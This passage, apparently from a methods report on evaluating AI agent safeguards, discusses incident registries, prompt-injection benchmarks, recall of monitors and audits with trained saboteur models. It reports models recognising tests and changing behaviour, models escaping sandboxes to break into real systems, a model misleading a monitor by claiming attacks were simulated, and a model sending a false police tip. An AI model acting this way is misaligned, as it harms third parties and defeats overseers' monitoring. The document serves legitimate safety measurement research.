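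The incidents differ in product, task and user as well as in configuration, so they do not provide a controlled comparison. The claim that the same model fails differently under different settings is an analytic generalisation, based on reading how each failure unfolded. One check by Wang and colleagues supports it. They drew 280 records at random from those their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, all of which fitted the existing 12 categories. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, so the categories seem more reliable than the counts.

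The incidents also show why a result for one safeguard may not carry over. An approval step can work well in one deployment and fail in another because the agent skips it, it does not cover the one operation that matters, or the people approving have stopped reading the requests. At Amazon, the agent had the standing of a person whom the sign-off was supposed to constrain. If a study reports only that "a human approved all high-risk actions", readers cannot tell which of these situations applies.

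Wang and colleagues wanted finer categories than two levels of autonomy, but incident reports rarely recorded approval requirements, background execution or the scope of the agent's actions consistently enough. Researchers who study a live deployment can supply this information themselves.

| What to report | Useful detail | Why the result may differ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Their number and skills, and whether they built the system | Builders phrase requests more precisely and notice odd output sooner |
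| Tasks | The mix of tasks, their length, and which actions are reversible | A check on shell commands does nothing for work done through web forms |
| Permissions | What the agent could read, change, delete or spend, on whose credentials, and what needed approval | An agent with read-only access cannot delete files, with or without the safeguard |
| Model version | The exact version and the date of every change | A newer model may drop an old mistake or make a new one |
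| Operator attention | Who read the output, how often, and how many approval requests they refused | An attentive operator catches failures that the safeguard let through |
| Observation period | Start and end dates, number of sessions, and interruptions | A short study misses rare failures and those that build up slowly |

### Why incident counts are not rates

Collections that span many organisations may help with the problem of relying on a single deployment. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and the coding separates harm to a real party from a demonstration that harm was possible. In 336 records a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm.

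The 24% share of records involving real harm depends heavily on how many security researchers publish their work, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent's failure does harm. Researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities make up 285 of the 487 records, and only five of those involved real harm. Of the other 202 records, which cover attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 did. A single security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with real harm. Leaving it out raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

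The same problem can produce a false finding about a safeguard. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of those involving agents that need approval before consequential actions and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But the two groups contain different kinds of records. Only two of the 25 approval-gated records describe an attack in the wild or a failure without an attacker, compared with 33 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure types as the whole registry, and got 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. They do not rely on the adjusted figures either, because some rest on one or two records, so the registry data are not enough to tell whether approval helps.

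Public registries also lack a denominator, such as the number of sessions or deployments in which a failure could have occurred. A product with 20 recorded incidents may be safer than one with five if it has a hundred times as many users. One record may cover a single victim or a campaign with thousands. People also rarely report cases in which a safeguard worked, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, therefore rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates or the effectiveness of controls.

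They recommend it for checking what a test leaves out, and try this on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in text that an agent retrieves. Its 1,054 cases correspond to three of the registry's twelve deployment surfaces: enterprise assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). None corresponds to, for example, a multi-agent system or an agent's memory store. Every case also involves an attacker, but 92 failures in the registry did not, and 87 of those did real harm. We would therefore learn nothing about accidents like the one at PocketOS from a perfect score on InjecAgent.

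The mapping involves some judgement, because InjecAgent runs all its tools in one generic harness. Its 1,054 cases are also less varied than their number suggests. They come from pairing each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacks, so every case shares its tool and its attack with other cases, much as sessions share a deployment.

### Simulated tools and models that recognise a test

A benchmark still differs from real use even when it runs on a better harness. *How we measure alignment*, published by OpenAI in December 2026, describes how the company replays recorded agent sessions with new models. A new model may call tools in ways the original never did, so a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and the recorded calls. This lets OpenAI test many models on the same realistic tasks, but inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal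 that the environment is artificial. In a fixed test set, an environment that looked real to one generation of models may also be easy for the next to identify as a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, its score misrepresents how it would behave in use, which is why *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026) classes the problem under external validity. A test can also mislead when the model takes it for real work, if it does not resemble the setting in which people later use the model. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this "evaluation-deployment mismatch", and making the test more convincing does not fix it.

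Models often recognise test environments as tests. *WARP*, a study of six models on four browser-agent benchmarks, including InjecAgent, asked models to classify the purpose of recorded runs. On every benchmark, the models labelled more than half of the runs as evaluations. OpenAI also tracks "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found metagaming in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of production traffic.

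These figures depend largely on what models write in their reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 risk report that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A run with no mention of a test is therefore weak evidence that the model believed the task was real.

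### OpenAI's comparison of tests and production

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in a test and in production. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a long task. The production data came from comparable situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Many people assume the opposite, that tests make a model look better because it behaves better when it knows it is being tested.

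The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases. Their success depended more on what they thought was being tested than on whether they noticed the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning identified the true objective, respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when it identified resistance to malicious instructions instead. This is probably because a warning in a file looks like planted text to a model that expects an attack, so ignoring it seems correct.

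Those percentages alone do not show that the guess caused the behaviour, because some versions of the task may have been both harder and more misleading. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

The experiment shows that a perceived objective can change test scores, but not how much of the gap between test and production this explains. The test and production cases were matched only approximately, as Infobae notes, so the warnings in real projects may have been clearer or easier to obey. Six models from one company are also a small sample. The test was still somewhat useful for comparing models, because those that scored better on it tended to do better in production.

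Other experiments point in both directions:

- In *WARP*, an explicit statement that the task was an evaluation cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark by 10.9 points. A sentence of the same length on another subject did not, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop.
- *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested a test and in 39% when it did not. Nobody assigned the awareness, so the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways.
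- *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a game in which agents can avoid running over animals at a cost. Telling Claude Sonnet that it was in an evaluation cut the share of animals killed from 19% to 10%, and had no significant effect on Claude Haiku. When the researchers told the models that the score counted animals killed, the share fell below 1% for both.
- In a quick test that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

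Authors therefore cannot assume that a test overstates or understates safety, because the direction depends on the model and on what the test appears to reward. They can report how often the reasoning mentioned a test, which objective it named, and the results for each group. A better check is to repeat part of the test with the objective stated, with a wrong objective stated, and with an irrelevant sentence of equal length. If the score hardly changes, test awareness is a smaller concern for that model. Authors need to repeat this check for each new model, as the two versions of Fable show.

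Tests built from real use seem to predict a model's behaviour after release better than tests built to be difficult. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulated deployment correctly forecast the direction of change for 12 of 13 categories of undesirable behaviour whose rate changed by more than half between models. A set of deliberately challenging prompts got seven right, about what chance would give. But few people other than the developer can repeat this work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot obtain the private conversations it requires.

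Production data also have weaknesses. When a safeguard blocks an action, evaluators cannot see what the agent would have done next. OpenAI notes that its internal usage reflects the habits of its researchers. Data from different models may also not be comparable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns against ranking the models it covers, because each one ran on a different, non-random part of the data.

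### Wording a claim to fit the evidence

The following examples use invented figures. Suppose a company tried a permission check on its own coding agent. An overbroad claim would be:

> Our permission check makes AI agents 60% less likely to take destructive actions.

A narrower version states where the figure came from and keeps the expected mechanism separate from it:

> We studied 5,000 sessions of one coding agent, which 40 engineers at one company used between March and May 2026. The agent ran on a single model version and could change test databases but not live ones. Destructive actions occurred in 5% of sessions with the check off and 2% with it on. We have no data from other deployments, so we cannot estimate how much the effect varies between them. The check inspects shell commands, so we expect it to help where agents delete data through the shell, but not where they delete it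 through a web service.

The last sentence is an analytic generalisation, and another team could test it and prove it wrong. "Further research should confirm these results in other settings" would not give that team a claim to test.

For a study in a test environment, an overbroad claim might be:

> The monitor stops 95% of prompt injections, so agents that use it can browse the web safely.

The evidence would support something closer to this:

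> The monitor stopped 570 of 600 malicious instructions that we placed on simulated web pages for one browser agent. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 58% of runs. The monitor stopped 97% of attacks in those runs and 92% in the rest, so the overall rate of 95% may be too high for live browsing. We did not test failures that occur without an attacker.

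## How missed failures distort the results

Suppose a study reports that a permission check cut destructive actions from 5% of sessions to 2%. Both figures include only the destructive actions that someone found. If the study missed others, the true rates are higher, and the reported reduction may also be wrong.

### Why studies report precision but not recall

Precision takes much less work to measure than recall. In the earlier example of 100,000 commands, the classifier flagged 483, of which 83 were dangerous. If a reviewer needs five minutes per command, checking the flagged commands takes about 40 hours, or half an hour for each dangerous one found. Checking the 99,517 unflagged commands would take about 8,300 hours, more than four years of full-time work. The reviewer would find the 17 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, after an average of nearly 490 hours of checking for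 each.

Operators notice poor precision sooner than poor recall, because users complain when false alarms interrupt them but not about failures they haven't noticed. Studies therefore usually report precision and omit recall. If a safeguard has 95% precision, 95% of the failures it reports are real, but readers can't tell whether it found nearly all the failures or only one in a hundred.

### How failures go unrecorded

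Some failures leave no log entry. In one of Wu's incidents, a new daily analysis job had passed its tests and appeared in the list of jobs, but nobody had added it to the schedule. It never ran, so it wrote no log for a scanner to check for errors. In another, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because macOS had denied them access. macOS had also denied access to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that Wu's system recorded as normal. The tools now record a refusal separately from an empty result.

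Logs can also disappear before anyone needs them. According to a commentary in SC Media, an evaluator who discovers a faulty test set-up months later can't tell which runs it affected if old logs have expired or someone changed the configuration without recording which runs used it.

A keyword search finds only the wording that its author expected. Wu's system had two warning messages for a mismatch between the job list and the schedule, but the pre-release check searched for only one of them, which helped hide the job that never ran. A search for error messages also fails when a language model has turned the error into fluent prose, as in the fabricated Hugging Face digest.

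Detectors can also miss whole types of attack. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, tested Nous, a safeguard that checks an agent's actions with fixed rules, an AI model and an audit of files and action sequences. Nous caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm, a benchmark about using agents for crimes such as hacking and harassment. It stopped only 4 of 27 attacks in AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions that make an agent act against its owner. Its rules were drawn from AgentHarm and covered things like dangerous shell commands, but the AgentDojo attacks used ordinary tools for sending money and email.

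A general-purpose language model with a short prompt flagged 16 of the same 27 attacks, which means many of them were detectable. But Zhang and Jiang gave the model the attacker's instruction instead of the agent's action, which may have made the attacks easier to detect.

An agent's explanations can also lead a monitor to miss a failure. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while maintaining that they were simulated. The monitor read the model's reasoning, accepted it and raised no alarm.

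Other failures go unrecorded because someone corrects them in conversation. Suppose an agent starts to delete branches on the shared server, the user types "no, only the local ones", and the agent restores what it deleted. The task ends well and no detector raises an alert, so a study that counts alerts or final outcomes records a success even though the agent exceeded its authority.

People may also discard a correct alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer. If a study counts only the alarms that reviewers confirm, such a mistake lowers its recall and makes its reported precision too low.

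### Failures that outlast the study

The failures in Wu's study went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest case, the user stopped receiving replies, which people notice much sooner than a backup that stops running. The agent had written its notes into a file that the system reserved for control messages. Every reply then became a standard acknowledgement, which the software removed before delivery.

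The silence times are right-truncated, although Wu describes them as right-censored. Nobody knows that a still-silent failure exists, so it does not enter the data at all. Right-censoring is a milder problem, in which researchers know a duration's minimum length but not when it ended. If a study closes while a known fault has been running for 40 days, for example, researchers can record "at least 40 days", and standard statistical methods can use that information.

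Suppose that failures begin at a steady rate during a 60-day study, which records only those discovered before it ends. A failure that goes undiscovered for 30 days is recorded only if it begins in the first 30 days.

| Time the failure stays silent | Share of such failures recorded |
|---|---|
| 13 hours | 99% |
| 15 days | 75% |
| 30 days | 50% |
| 54 days | 10% |
| 60 days or more | 0% |

If 20 failures last 13 hours and another 20 last 54 days, the study will record about 20 of the first kind and two of the second. The recorded failures last about 5 days on average, while the true average is 27. Researchers could correct for this by giving each recorded 54-day failure a weight of ten, but two cases are a weak basis for doing so. Weighting also cannot account for failures that last longer than the study, because the study records none of them.

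Truncation can also make results appear to improve over time when they haven't. Wu reports that incidents became less frequent in the five weeks after the system adopted a rule to remove complexity before adding new protections, but cautions that there may be other explanations. If a study dates incidents by when they began, its last weeks will look better than they were, because failures that began then have had less time to be discovered.

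Authors can reduce the problem by recording when each failure began and when someone discovered it, and by waiting before they finalize the count. No one noticed until 28 September that the two jobs had started saving empty notes in late April, so a count of spring failures finalized in June would have missed both.

### Effects on rates, failure types and comparisons

After reviewers remove false alarms, the failure rate a study reports is roughly the true rate multiplied by recall. If failures occur in 5% of sessions and the study finds 60% of them, it will report about 3%.

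Recall also differs between kinds of failure, which distorts each kind's share of the recorded failures. On Zhang and Jiang's own benchmark of 300 harmful scenarios, Nous without its final audit caught every credential leak but only 43% of hijackings, in which an attacker takes lasting control of the agent. If 100 of each occurred, the log would contain 100 leaks and 43 hijackings, so hijackings would make up 30% of recorded failures instead of half.

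Adding the final audit raised the share of hijackings caught to 93%. In a live system, adding it would more than double the number of recorded hijackings, even if they happened just as often as before.

These recall figures may not hold elsewhere, because Zhang and Jiang wrote the benchmark after tuning Nous. On AgentDojo, Nous stopped none of the three attacks that they classed as credential leaks.

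For a comparison with and without a safeguard, what matters most is whether recall stayed the same. The following figures are invented.

| What really happened | Real failures, without → with | Recall, without → with | Recorded failures | Apparent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard halved failures | 100 → 50 | 60% → 60% | 60 → 30 | 50% |
| The safeguard did nothing and logging got worse | 100 → 100 | 60% → 30% | 60 → 30 | 50% |
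| The safeguard halved failures and logging improved | 100 → 50 | 40% → 80% | 40 → 40 | None |

The first two cases produce identical records. Even in the first case, where the reported percentage reduction in failures is correct, the study reports 30 prevented failures when the safeguard prevented 50.

Wu's system had a fault that could produce the second case. A daily audit ran hundreds of checks, but its summary counted only those that reported a failure and ignored those that crashed. It therefore printed that every rule held even when some checks had crashed. Each additional crash would have left one less check that could report a failure.

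A safeguard can also lower recall by replacing the process that used to reveal failures. Some of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's test of its auto mode classifier were on record because an employee had refused them. When a classifier takes over most approvals, employees refuse fewer actions, so a count based on refusals would fall even if the agent attempted as many dangerous actions as before. Authors who compare two periods should therefore report any change in logging, detectors or review between those periods.

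### When a search finds nothing

Suppose researchers examine 300 independent sessions and find no failures. If they would have noticed every failure, the calculation used earlier for three replays gives an upper 95% bound of about 1% on *p*, the chance that a session fails. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of sessions.

If the detector finds only a share *r* of failures, a session produces a detected failure with probability *r* × *p*. The 1% bound then applies to *r* × *p*, so the bound on the true failure rate *p* is 1% divided by *r*.

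| Recall | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |

If the true failure rate is 2%, 300 sessions contain six failures on average. A detector with 50% recall would find three of them on average and none about 5% of the time.

Recall is usually uncertain too. If Nous had monitored the 300 sessions with the recall it showed on AgentDojo, 14.8% (4 of 27), the bound would be 6.7%. But the 95% interval for that recall is 5.9% to 32.5%, so the bound could be from about 3% to 17%.

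If a detector's recall is unknown, finding no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate, because a detector that is switched off also finds none. The same applies to any kind of failure the detector cannot detect, however high its average recall. The statement "We observed no failures in 300 sessions" is complete only if the paper also describes the search method and the share of failures it would be expected to find.

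### Why agreement between two safeguards is not recall

Zhang and Jiang also ran Nous in shadow mode for more than 11 days, alongside the rule-based safeguard that already protected a live multi-agent system. The two gave the same verdict on 99.47% of 30,204 tool calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the rule-based safeguard had passed, which Zhang and Jiang count as real failures. In most of these, an agent read information and then sent it outside the owner's circle of trust. Nous also blocked four legitimate calls that the rule-based safeguard had allowed.

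Those 161 calls account for all the disagreement, so Nous passed nothing that the old safeguard blocked. This is good evidence that Nous kept the old safeguard's coverage. The 157 extra detections are less certain because, as Zhang and Jiang acknowledge, the developer checked only a sample of them and knew Nous's verdict when checking.

Agreement of 99.47% between two safeguards does not measure their accuracy, since two safeguards that allowed every call would agree 100% of the time. Most of an agent's calls are harmless, so any two safeguards that rarely block will agree on nearly all of them. Failures that both safeguards missed also count as agreement.

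Suppose both safeguards blocked the same 43 real failures (an invented number), bringing Nous's total catches to 200. If they missed no others, Nous's recall was 100%. If they both missed another 200, its recall was 50%, and if they both missed another 1,800, it was 10%. The agreement is 99.47% in all three cases.

There is reason to expect that the two safeguards missed some of the same attacks, because both relied at least partly on rules. Zhang and Jiang found that Nous could not recognise a payment to an attacker when the amount and recipient looked plausible. Nous did not have the user's request to compare the payment with, and a rule-based safeguard without that information would probably pass the same payment.

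After the trial, Nous became the main safeguard, and Zhang and Jiang saw no regressions. How much this result shows depends on how well they could have detected one. Estimating how many failures both safeguards missed requires additional evidence, such as planted failures or a review of calls that both passed.

### How Anthropic's count of incidents grew

Anthropic's searches of its own records in 2026 show how a count of failures can grow as the search widens. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then looked for similar events in its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

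Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of these organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

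Anthropic said in August that it had not found the incidents sooner because its monitoring work had concentrated on agents in internal use and had missed evaluations, especially those built by outside partners. Apart from some high-risk evaluations, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six incidents, and a random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

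| Announced | Material searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs | Three incidents |
| 9 September | Further transcripts with internet access, identified in August | A fourth incident, from January |
| 9 September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four, and no others of similar or worse severity |
| 9 October | Evaluations and internal use | Four categories of less severe actions |

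The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic says its first search covered transcripts "in which we believed Claude could have obtained internet access". It relied on AI agents for that search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts that "also turned out to have internet access", and the fourth incident was in that set.

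The fourth incident was probably outside the 141,006 runs, though the wording is not conclusive. If it was outside, the first search may have found every incident in the runs it covered. The fault was then in the list of runs, and the remedy is a better record of which runs had internet access. If the incident was among the 141,006, the search found three of at least four incidents, so its recall was at most 75%, and the remedy is a better detector.

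The wider search covered reinforcement learning environments, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from subagents (agents that work for another agent). A first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again, which was a useful check, but all four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they provide little evidence about whether the first stage would pick up a different kind of incident.

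Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further cases, such as submitting real forms and working around access restrictions. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, these cases emerged from the transcript review that began in July. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip was sent on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later.

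The first search covered only cybersecurity evaluations, so it excluded the cases from internal use. It probably also excluded the false tip, because the model was carrying out example tasks on ordinary web pages. The October cases are consistent with the result of the wider search, which ruled out only incidents "of similar or worse severity". Anthropic considers the new cases significantly less severe and refers to them as those identified "to date". Authors should state the severity threshold whenever they report that a search found nothing more, because a reader who remembered the September result as "no other incidents" would have been wrong.

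The counts do not give a meaningful failure rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. Dividing the seven runs in all four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives about 1.5 in 100 million, which is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so gave the model little opportunity to attack a real system. A meaningful rate would use only the runs in which the model could reach the internet, and in July Anthropic did not have a complete list of those runs.

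## Measuring or bounding the share of failures found

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows how little flagged cases alone reveal about recall. If detectors flag 40 of 10,000 runs and reviewers confirm 36 of them as failures, precision is 90%. But any number of the 9,960 unflagged runs could also be failures, so recall could be anywhere from 0.4% to 100%. Collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow that range.

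Evaluators can narrow the uncertainty about the share of failures found by reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases, planting failures, or comparing detectors that worked separately. A fourth procedure bounds the chance that the next run produces a previously unseen kind of failure.

### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases

1. List every case that no detector flagged, including runs that crashed or produced no output.
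2. Draw a random sample from the list.
3. Ask reviewers to judge each case against the study's criterion. Mix in some flagged cases and hide the detectors' verdicts, so that reviewers do not expect every case to be fine.
4. Multiply the share of failures among the sampled unflagged cases by the number of unflagged cases. This estimates how many failures the detectors missed.
5. Divide the confirmed failures by the confirmed and missed failures together, and report an interval.

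In the example, reviewers check 500 of the 9,960 unflagged runs and find two failures, a rate of 0.4%. At that rate, the detectors missed about 40 failures, and recall is 36 out of 76, or 47%. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only two failures. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 5 to 143, which puts recall between roughly 20% and 88%.

The main drawback is the reviewing time, which is about 42 hours for 500 runs at five minutes each. Reviewing 2,000 runs and finding eight failures would narrow the range for recall to about 31% to 68%. Reviewers would have to read about 6,000 of the 9,960 runs to estimate the number of missed failures to within ten. Even a sample of 500 runs with no failures is compatible with up to about 60 missed failures and a recall as low as 38%.

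Chang and Zhang show that the required sample size depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of detectors. In their example, 192 reviews are enough to estimate the missed share of 1,000 items to within five percentage points. Agent failures are often too rare for that margin to be useful. For 10,000 runs, a five-point margin is 500 runs, much larger than an estimate of 40.

Reviewers can make better use of the same hours by sampling risky runs at a higher rate. They might split the unflagged runs into 1,000 that contain a delete or send command and 8,960 that don't, and draw 250 at random from each group. To estimate the number of failures in each group, they multiply the failure rate in its sample by the group's size. If reviewers instead pick runs that look suspicious, they may find more failures but can't estimate how many remain.

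The method makes no assumption about how the detectors work, but it assumes that reviewers recognise a failure when they read one. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had two people separately read 80 test conversations with an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. One marked 15 defects and the other nine, with eight in common. If the reviewers in the earlier example recognise only 70% of failures, the number missed rises from 40 to 57 and recall falls to 39%, so the usual error is to overstate recall.

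Reviewers and detectors also need to use the same definition of the behaviour they are labelling. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), agents used a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values, and a detector recorded whether they checked those values. The detector counted a check only if the agent repeated the calculation, but agents often replaced a wrong value with the right one without doing so. The detector and human reviewers agreed only weakly on whether agents had checked (kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

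A review of unflagged cases can also reveal why a detector missed them. The coffee brand's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, in which a human reviewer found 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and never used the notes written by its AI judge. In a set of 220 conversations that the gate also passed, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, so a better judge would not have changed the gate's results until someone connected it to the gate.

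### Planting failures

Planting failures avoids the search through thousands of sound runs.

1. Choose kinds of failure from real incident records, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.
2. Insert them into a copy of the system and remove any sign of the insertion.
3. Check that each one breaks the stated criterion and nothing else.
4. Run the safeguard as usual, without hinting at what to look for or how many failures there are.
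5. Count the share found for each kind, and include clean cases to measure false alarms.

Planting known failures and counting how many a safeguard finds measures its recall for planted failures. Applying that figure to real failures assumes that they are as easy to find as the planted ones. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, cites a study of conventional software in which tests that caught more seeded faults also tended to catch more real ones. Such a correlation helps to compare two safeguards, but each safeguard's recall can still differ between planted and real failures.

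They did differ when Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested the repository's monthly AI audit for outdated documentation. The test used a copy of the repository from just before a clean-up that corrected 47 outdated statements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted 20 more errors in the copy and hid the edits from the version-control system. Three models each ran the audit three times.

| Model | Planted errors found (of 20) | Real errors found (of 47) |
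|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 65.0% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.0% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 41.1% |

Sonnet found 80% of the 20 planted errors, and an average run found about 23 of the real ones. An author relying on the planted result would divide 23 by 80% and estimate 29 real errors in total, but there were at least 47. The 95% interval for the 80% figure is about 56% to 94%, but it doesn't account for the planted errors being easier for all three models.

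The real recall was probably lower still. An earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47 errors, so the list is skewed towards errors that an AI can find. The list was also incomplete, since the nine runs found nine genuine errors that were not on it.

The gap may come from the kinds of error planted. Across all nine runs, the models found every mismatched schedule (27 of 27) but only a third of the wrong descriptions of what a script does (6 of 18) and of the outdated deadlines (3 of 9). Recall would have been 33% on a test with only the last two kinds and 84% on a test without them. Authors should therefore report recall for each kind of planted error and explain how they chose the mix.

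*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a larger gap between results on planted and natural failures. Dubey's monitors learn what healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when a run departs from that pattern. They caught between 48% and 100% of planted loops, depending on the data set. When Dubey applied them unchanged to natural failures, they ranked those failures no better than chance and caught one of three fabrications. There were few natural failures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Dubey could not plant fabrications in a live run, so a test built only from planted failures would have excluded them.

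Planted tests also tend to put one failure in each case, but a run that has gone wrong may contain several. Xue built 100 sets of three matched records of agent actions, each set having one record with no defects, one with a single defect and one with two. In the trading records, for example, the first defect was a position above the permitted limit, and the second was an unrecorded change to the approved trade. Two AI models audited all the records, with instructions to list every broken rule.

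Adding the second defect lowered recall of the first in five of six combinations of model and data source. The median change was a drop of 27 percentage points, and three drops remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest drop was from 100% to 48%. In the sixth combination, recall rose from 90% to 95%, which could be chance. Xue tested only one pairing of defects in each domain, so other pairings may behave differently. Still, authors who plant one failure per run should say that their recall may not hold for runs with several.

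Xue's study also shows the value of the third and fifth steps. In an earlier version, one edit broke two rules but the answer key listed only one, so the models lost marks for a correct finding. In the new version, the model that more often reported both defects would have looked like the better auditor if the test had not included 100 clean records, but it reported at least one problem in 98 of them.

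A planted fault may also never cause a failure. In one of Adeniji and colleagues' runs, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, but Claude Opus 4.8 continued with the correct answer, 6. A study that counts this as a failure its monitor missed understates the monitor's recall. Authors should decide in advance whether to include such faults in the denominator when calculating recall.

### Testing a whole assessment with deliberately flawed models

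Researchers can also plant the flaw in the model itself to test a complete assessment instead of one detector. They train a model to misbehave in a known way and give it to assessors alongside sound models, without telling them which is which.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the alignment audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two versions without that training. An automated agent tested all five models, and a researcher given two hours with its results classified all five correctly.

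The automated agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts had almost always identified the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher recovered it by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. Testing only the transcript-level detector would not have revealed this weakness.

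Three saboteurs are too few to estimate recall well. Even if they were a random sample of such models, finding all three would give a 95% lower bound on recall of only 37%. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding their behaviour, so the result does not extend to models that conceal theirs. The test was harder than a real audit in that the sound models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, but easier in that the saboteurs also caused damage in work unrelated to Anthropic.

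A flawed model must also resemble the models it stands in for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should show the flaw reliably and otherwise stay as capable as the original model. If the training has damaged its general ability, assessors may notice the damage instead of the flaw.

### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate the total number of failures using two detectors. Researchers run both on the same cases without giving either the other's results, have reviewers confirm every alert, and count the failures that both found.

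Suppose the first detector finds 30 real failures and the second finds 24, with 12 in common. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all failures, its 24 imply a total of 60:

estimated total = (30 × 24) / 12 = 60

Together the detectors found 42 different failures, so their joint recall is 70%. A commonly used 95% interval for the total number of failures runs from about 48 to 84, which puts joint recall between 50% and 87%. The method takes little reviewing because reviewers read only flagged cases.

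The formula assumes that a failure found by one detector is no more or less likely than any other failure to be found by the second. This is rarely true, because both detectors tend to find obvious failures and miss subtle ones. Suppose there are 100 failures, 40 of which neither detector can find. The detectors could still find 30 and 24 of the other 60, with 12 in common. The formula would again give an estimate of 60 failures, though joint recall is only 42%.

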